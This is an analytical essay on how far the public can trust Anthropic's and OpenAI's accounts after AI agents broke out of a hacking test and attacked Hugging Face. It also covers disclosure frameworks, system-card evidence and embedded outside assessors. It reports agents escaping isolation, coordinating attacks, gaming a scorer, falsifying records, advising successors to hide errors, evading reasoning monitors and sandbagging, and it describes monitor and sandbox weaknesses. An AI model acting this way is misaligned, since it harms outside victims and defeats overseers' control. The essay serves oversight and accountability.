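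Anthropic withdrew its promise publicly before the incidents came to light, which is more honest than breaking it in secret. But the company has shown that it will revise a commitment that becomes too burdensome, so readers have reason to put less weight on later promises, such as its September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The summer's pauses are somewhat better evidence of its priorities because they delayed work it wanted to do, though it is unclear how much the company lost by pausing.

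### Whether disclosure earned any credit

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a list of questions on 10 August. He asked how often in the past year its models had acted outside their permitted environment, whether anyone had warned the company, and whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic answered two weeks later. In his reply of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and complained that Anthropic had fully answered fewer than half of his questions and had not released the logs.

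Casar did not credit Anthropic for disclosing the incidents quickly. He noted that it had started looking two days after OpenAI's announcement, and that nothing in its answer suggested its own systems would have caught the break-ins. He also asked whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. By 10 September it had disclosed the fourth. Anthropic had found the overlooked records in August but still counted three incidents in its post of 31 August. It may not have finished examining the records by then.

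He also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claim that the filters on its released products would have prevented the attacks. Anthropic has since partly answered this objection. It ran those filters on the first three incidents, reported that they would have blocked all of them, and published the record of the PyPI attack for others to study. In July it had promised to release a lightly redacted version of that record within a week.

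Lawyers who advise businesses found the July disclosure useful. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told companies using AI agents that two such announcements in nine days did not prove an industry-wide pattern, but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Lawyers can value this information without trusting the company that disclosed it.

Anthropic also disclosed failures that outsiders might never have found. In its August Risk Report, it revealed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats involving contractors, over eleven months ending in April 2026. The Next Web considered this the report's most serious disclosure, although most of the press led on the alignment rating. Anthropic had presented those filters as a condition of releasing its more capable models safely, so the gap bears directly on its earlier assurances. A reader who only counted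 failures would think worse of Anthropic after this report than of a company that had never checked for them.

METR's review may do more for Anthropic's credibility than the company's own posts can. Under the agreement Anthropic described in September, METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension. METR will also examine the January incident, which Anthropic has so far studied only briefly.

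## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI first described the break-in on 21 July 2026, in an announcement that prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI's later accounts were mostly worse for the company. In the ten weeks after the announcement, it also paused training twice, released a model that it rated a critical hacking risk, and shelved a planned successor.

### The break-in and who noticed it

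In early July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, and switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

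The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

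Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI system was responsible but that it didn't know which model was behind it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later they connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

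In the worked example, a developer either disclosed its failure or left it to outsiders to find. This case falls between the two, because Hugging Face found the break-in and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward within a day of finding out. But Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and was still investigating, so OpenAI would have risked exposure by keeping quiet.

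### From a security incident to misaligned behaviour

OpenAI (2026) first described a "security incident" in which its models had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test. On that account, the main fault lay in the barriers around the models. Newport, a computer scientist, went further, arguing that systems in ExploitGym are designed to break into servers and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

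By 26 August OpenAI had changed its view. It said the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and blamed alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The agents' written reasoning supports this. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. One hesitated, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

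Those refusals count against Newport's claim that the agents only did what OpenAI had built them to do, because they show that an agent could tell where its task ended. METR also found that each agent had instructions to use only one specified flaw. But Newport's complaint about sloppiness is well supported.

The change of diagnosis matters for OpenAI's later system cards because better isolation can fix leaks in a test environment but can't remove a tendency in the model. Newer models may share that tendency if OpenAI trained them in a similar way. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and some elaborate forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

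The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July OpenAI said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. METR found that they already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They thought it might check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

### Warnings since May

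In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security staff opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen. By 8 July, the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepted the criticism, though its wording varied. It wrote in its technical report, which Forlini quotes, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it published the same day that they should have triggered one.

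OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had improved that version using lessons from the incident, so the estimate has the same weakness as Anthropic's test of its own monitor.

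On this account, the break-in was a competence failure because staff isolated the agents badly, left a monitor off and didn't pass on a warning. But that classification relies largely on what OpenAI has said, because the outside investigators did not examine what happened in May or how the company handled it.

Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the prompt the company had given the agents and contained much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own review. METR's description of the instructions partly makes up for the missing prompt.

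### Six days on site

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but spent six days there in total. OpenAI invited them back in early August so that it could answer questions about the records it had given them. After they noted that these records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again in mid-August to provide a fuller set. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

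The investigators' main evidence was the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and written. Most were far too long for a person to read in the time available, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

The investigators checked some of this work by hand but acknowledged that they often had to defer to the agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case did not make clear that it had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators noticed no lies from Sol but were not confident they would have caught one.

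The investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. The investigators could not rule out more serious tampering, because agents had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems before the company copied the messages.

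OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the training runs in which the behaviour began and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess the company's repairs or see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators wrote that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

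The investigators' counts of agents and messages are much more secure than their explanation of why the agents attacked. The counts come from stored records, and an error of 10 percent would not change the overall account. The explanation relies on the agents' written reasoning, much of which other agents had selected and summarised. Readers also can't determine from the investigation whether OpenAI fixed the cause. METR has since called for deeper access in such cases, including the ability to search training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reported.

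### The incidents that came out later

On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe or as large. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

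The two statements are consistent, since OpenAI had said in July that its review was unfinished, and some of the 100 cases may have been trivial. But anyone who took the July list as complete would have badly underestimated how many outsiders were affected.

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had filled a German wiki with their own activity. Its leaders had known for weeks by then, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If that is accurate, it damages OpenAI's credibility more than the missed warnings in May, because it means the leaders chose not to disclose an incident they knew about. Later in September, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

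In June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also got access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not mention this in its July posts, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. OpenAI acknowledged the case at a parliamentary hearing.

How much this delay should count against OpenAI depends on when its staff discovered the access. If they discovered it during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack, much of the delay came from failing to detect it, but if they knew in June or July, it came from failing to tell the victim. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face had noticed it. How OpenAI treated victims who had noticed nothing is a better guide to how it will behave when it could easily stay silent.

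### A framework for disclosing incidents

OpenAI responded to the criticism over the wiki by saying it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misaligned behaviour. It published an incident-disclosure framework on 16 September.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, already covered reports to outsiders in its section on critical safety incidents. The company had also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. As The Next Web pointed out, a wiki full of agents does not clearly count as either. A separate disclosure framework is meant to cover cases like that one, in which a model does something its developer did not intend and outsiders have reason to know, even if nobody has suffered serious harm.

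The effect of any such framework depends heavily on when the reporting period begins. Under a 15-day deadline that began when OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet, in late May, the public would have heard by mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If the period had begun when security staff connected the agents to Hugging Face, on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until early August. A rule that counts from when managers recognise an incident also gives a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents.

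The framework soon had its first test. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that a research model gained limited access to the internet during training on 20 September, and that OpenAI had published an account by 25 September. OpenAI disclosed this incident much faster than the wiki or Medicare incidents, although it was also under far more scrutiny by then. OpenAI wrote the framework and can revise it, as Anthropic revised its pledge to pause, but outsiders can still measure later delays against the published standard.

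### A critical rating and a wide release

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack, and that its largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework. The attack was only part of the reason, as OpenAI had also found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by thezvi).

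In the same month, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports. The other groups may do the work just as well, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible for it.

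On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, after adding safety and security requirements.

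Two days after the rating, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to offer the model to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers over the following days. OpenAI therefore mainly restricted access to the model's hacking abilities. A small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with more defenders to follow, while everyone else got a version meant to refuse such requests.

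That arrangement works only as well as the refusals and filters behind it. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

### The evidence about Astra's behaviour

OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not launch an attack of its own, as the agents had in July. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added honeypots, tempting targets that the model is not supposed to touch. The British institute AISI ran a different test on a pre-release version of Astra. The test's results, reported on 28 September, appear in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

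| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to reach a forbidden target in the honeypot test | OpenAI | 56% of tests | 0% |
| Completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task, in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | OpenAI | Baseline | About half as many |

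The first two tests rank the models in opposite orders, even though both testers had switched off protections against hacking. One possible reason is that AISI's figures count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. For example, if both models had attempted an attack in 35 percent of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 83 percent of its attempts but Sol in only 18 percent, the results would match AISI's figures without Astra being any more willing to attack. But that would also mean that Astra's restraint in OpenAI's honeypot test had not carried over to AISI's simulation. The number of successful attacks also matters more to potential targets than the model's inclinations do.

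OpenAI's launch page for Astra, published two days after the safety post, gives a different rate for Sol, 48 percent, in what appears to be the same test. The difference hardly affects the comparison with Astra's rate of zero, but it suggests that the figure depends on details of the version or the scoring.

On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the honeypot test related to Astra's training. It also cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The relation to training matters because a model trained on similar situations may avoid those traps but still fall into others.

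A test can also miss rare behaviour that is dangerous when many agents work at once. In July, one agent started the message board that the others used to organise the attack. If one agent in 1,000 would do this, a test with 300 agents would have a 74 percent chance of finding none, but a run with 20,000 would contain about 20.

The most worrying result in the card came from OpenAI itself. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors.

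This weakens one of the company's main fixes. After July, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning to stop the next attack early, then released a model whose reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Readers also have reason to put less weight on other evidence in the card that depends on reading Astra's reasoning.

### The September pause

The research model got online on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run. OpenAI blamed a configuration error, said it had contained the incident, and paused the training and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training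 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The September incident shows that the August repairs were incomplete. But OpenAI caught it and stopped the training run, whereas in July its agents had been attacking Hugging Face for days before anyone at the company knew. OpenAI reported that its break-out exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that takes more effort.

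On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so readers have only OpenAI's word for it.

OpenAI introduced new products despite the pause. On 22 September it added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card, and a week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. After the July attack, OpenAI had found that some agents took bigger risks as they spent more effort on a hard task, so always-on agents deserve particularly careful testing.

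### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI's next release came seven weeks later, on 17 November, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both were available immediately to outside developers and to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers in OpenAI's work and coding products. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It treated GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model, as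 the predecessor.

OpenAI also added filters for some hacking requests and said it was working to give more vetted security specialists access with fewer restrictions, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report. Filters on users' requests help against misuse but do much less to stop a model from going beyond what its users have authorised, which was the fault reported in GPT-6.1.

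On one reading of this episode, OpenAI's internal tests now decide what it releases. The company had not announced any victims of GPT-6.1 and had a commercial reason to release it. In Sobel's model, costly conduct such as holding back a profitable launch counts the most. The decision also fits OpenAI's other conduct since July, including two pauses in training and delays to Astra.

On the other reading, outsiders cannot tell why OpenAI made the decision. The public learned of it from a newspaper, and there was no system card for the model or published score that the model had failed to reach. OpenAI may have had a rule that required it to stop, or its executives may have decided that another incident would be too embarrassing that month. They may also have expected GPT-6.2 to be a better and cheaper product.

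Invented figures can show how much this matters. Suppose readers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI's tests bind its decisions. Suppose also that a company with binding tests would shelve such a model 90 percent of the time, and a company without them 30 percent of the time. Shelving the model should then raise their estimate from 50 to 75 percent. But in the week of a training pause and disclosures about government websites, even a company that usually ignored its tests might have held the model back. If the chance of that was 70 percent, the estimate should rise only to 56 percent.

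It is easier to believe that GPT-6.1 misbehaved than that a rule stopped its release, because a developer has little reason to invent a bad result. It remains unclear how bad a result must be to stop a release. GPT-6 Astra went beyond its task in 29 percent of AISI's runs, and OpenAI kept selling it. AISI ran those tests with the released product's filters switched off, and GPT-6.1 may have done much worse, but outsiders cannot compare the two models without scores from the same test.

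The evidence so far supports the modest conclusion that a bad result can stop a release at OpenAI when the company is already under pressure. Readers could learn more from GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI published all three models' results on the test that GPT-6.1 failed, along with the threshold it had set beforehand. They could then see whether the same rule had stopped one model and allowed the others. The outside assessors that OpenAI reached agreements with in November could check the figures.

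## Outside assessors inside OpenAI: what they may see, test and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator with that access could compare a system card with the test records behind it, or ask an engineer why a score had changed.

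Anthropic announced its arrangement in mid-October. METR staff would get access to Anthropic's offices, hardware, and internal tools and systems, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the designs of its models), which it thought too likely to leak. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own model development. NPR reported that the assessment had raised concern in the field about how soon AI might build more powerful AI on its own.

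Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, thought the arrangement compared poorly. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice, while METR was sending six people. Krell expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with an employee's access.

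On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge when it cited the accord.

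### Four agreements with different terms

Apollo Research studies whether models scheme, or secretly work against what their developers intend. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, investigates how models behave. Goodfire works on interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal activity. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The table compares their terms, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's descriptions as thezvi quotes them. Transluce will look at reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

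| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question studied | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own checks missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What does internal activity reveal about faults during training? |
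| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; training data, test results and monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
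| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Unclear | METR takes none for its risk assessments | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| OpenAI's approval of personnel | Unclear | Unclear | Required for each person | Unclear |
| Redaction right | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Unclear |
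| Who receives the full report | Unclear | Unclear | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not attempt it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Subversion here includes a model's attempts to weaken the controls on its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users.

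The other three claims depend partly on the one about reasoning. If a model can plan sabotage without writing anything suspicious, clean transcripts from its work inside OpenAI are weak evidence that it isn't doing so. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before each piece of written reasoning, which may make that reasoning less revealing. An assessor can test for this problem by experimenting on the models. Knowing the architecture would help, but AI companies are less willing to share that than anything else.

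METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments, within one training run. OpenAI said the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, which was for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a test of OpenAI's monitoring software but have not settled what it will cover.

Transluce's question matters most to readers of system cards because it concerns the tests behind them. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's honesty tests miss many deceptive models, every clean result from those tests would be less credible, including results for models already on sale. If it finds that the tests work well, those results would be more credible.

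Goodfire's work is closer to engineering help. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to fix problems, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. thezvi wrote that this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make the models safer, but it should not count as a fourth independent opinion on OpenAI's claims.

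Payment is less of a concern for the two groups known to refuse it, though unpaid assessors still want to be invited back. Transluce takes no fee for the pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on how reinforcement learning can lead models to favour what a grader rewards over what a user asked for. That experience will help Apollo find faults, but it can do much of this research only if OpenAI keeps cooperating.

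None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of such an evaluator. So the agreements offer no way to learn why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether it applied the same rule to GPT-6.2. Transluce may get closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

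### What employees may tell an assessor

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to about confidential matters, though the assessors can ask it to add people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person, NPR reports.

Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

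Suppose an engineer at Tessel tells an assessor that the company's monitoring software was off for a week in October. Under Apollo's rule, the assessor could publish this if Tessel confirmed it in writing or if the software's logs showed a gap. If Tessel refused to confirm it and the logs were outside the agreed scope, the public would presumably learn only that the assessor had asked for an attestation about monitoring and not received one.

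The rule helps keep assessors from publishing employees' mistakes about their own company's systems. A formal statement also commits the company, as Cruise's written report to NHTSA did. But the rule lets the developer decide which of its employees' statements become public, except when the assessor has other evidence.

Assessors without other evidence are in a weak position, so their access to records matters. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages show what employees thought before they knew an outsider would ask. At Cruise, planning notes revealed that a lawyer had understood how much the dragging mattered. Investigators might never have found those notes if they could read only the documents Cruise selected.

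### What a redaction can remove

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for their conclusions. Transluce must show OpenAI its report before publishing it, and OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control. Disputes between the two are settled entirely within OpenAI and its foundation. Transluce can take them to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

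Imagine that Tessel lets an assessor check whether training ever rewarded its next model, Tessel-5, for hiding a mistake. The assessor's full report states:

*We read 300 training episodes, chosen at random, and found none in which the model earned a reward by hiding a mistake. We conclude that training did not significantly encourage concealment.*

A reader can do something with this. Finding no cases in 300 random episodes means, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 percent. Now suppose that Tessel asks the assessor to remove the number of episodes and how they were chosen, because these details would help a competitor. The published version reads:

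*We read [redacted] training episodes and found none in which the model earned a reward by hiding a mistake. We conclude that training did not significantly encourage concealment.*

The conclusion is the same and may be correct, but nobody can check how well the evidence supports it. If the assessor had read only 30 episodes, the true rate could be as high as 9.5 percent. In a training run of one million episodes, that would mean up to 95,000 rewarded cover-ups, compared with about 10,000 if the assessor had read 300. If Tessel had picked the episodes itself, the sample would put no upper limit on the rate.

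The assessor could add that the redaction removed the sample size, and that the sample was large enough. Readers would then rely on the assessor's judgement instead of Tessel's. That is an improvement if the assessor is competent and has no stake in the result, but other researchers could not catch the assessor's mistakes.

Apollo obtained a promise from OpenAI not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. The promise may be hard to enforce, since evidence of misbehaviour is often confidential for other reasons. For example, a transcript of a model cheating in training also shows what the training environment looks like, and OpenAI could object to publishing it for that reason alone.

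Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a bigger gap than a few redacted lines would be. If OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on its released models but badly on one like the research model that attacked Hugging Face, Transluce could publish only the good results. Transluce does not say whether the ban would end if OpenAI later released the model. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so someone outside management will see them. The FDA also received consultants' unedited reports, but unlike the committee, it is an outside regulator.

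These terms are still better than those of the summer's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring software, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI's people accompanied them on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

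### How to read a refused request

Assessors can also publish that OpenAI withheld information from them. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it might be embarrassing. Apollo may describe these limits publicly, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will list what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

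A developer's refusal to share records is only modest evidence that they contain something damaging, because honest companies also keep secrets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of training records has a 20 percent chance of containing something damaging, and that a developer would refuse to share damaging records 60 percent of the time and harmless ones 40 percent of the time. A refusal then raises the chance that the records are damaging to 27 percent. If the developer refused to share harmless records only 5 percent of the time, a refusal would raise that chance to 75 percent.

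The assessor is well placed to tell whether OpenAI is withholding information to protect commercial secrets or for some other reason. If OpenAI declines to share a model's design, readers can assume that any company would do the same. If it declines to list the dates when its monitors were off, commercial secrecy is a much less likely explanation. A report is therefore far more useful if it names the kind of record OpenAI withheld than if it mentions only "certain limitations on access".

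Readers should also not treat an inconclusive report as a pass. If Apollo writes that it could not determine whether models had attempted subversion inside OpenAI, readers should consider such attempts about as likely as they did before Apollo's assessment.

### The three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, while it was finalising contracts with the assessors. According to the *Journal* article in Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the designs of its models. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person on the messaging app Signal to disappear.

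OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers after an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

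The researchers dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation. Understanding AI reports the reasons each said they were given. Korbak said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked secrets, which he denied. Wang said the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, that she had asked OpenAI to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

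Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. Someone leaking secrets would likely use disappearing messages, but plenty of people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI's denial of retaliation doesn't help much either because, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had fired people for their criticism would have strong reasons not to admit it.

The dismissals could make the assessments less informative even if OpenAI was right. Its employees have now seen colleagues who worked with outside safety organisations lose their jobs over what they allegedly told an outsider, so someone who has noticed a problem may decide not to tell Apollo. The new rules could help in one respect, because they give employees on the approved list clear permission to talk, which Korbak apparently thought he already had.

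In a post that thezvi reproduces, Balesni later wrote that he had seen outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access. He wrote that he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

### "No standards" for embedded assessment

Many critics make the same comparison with Altman's promise. Von Arx objected to the narrow scopes and the pre-approved contacts, and said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI could approve members of some of the teams and had given each assessor different terms. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi viewed the pilots more favourably as a first step, calling the assessors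 credible and their questions valuable, but agreed that the pilots did not fulfil the promise.

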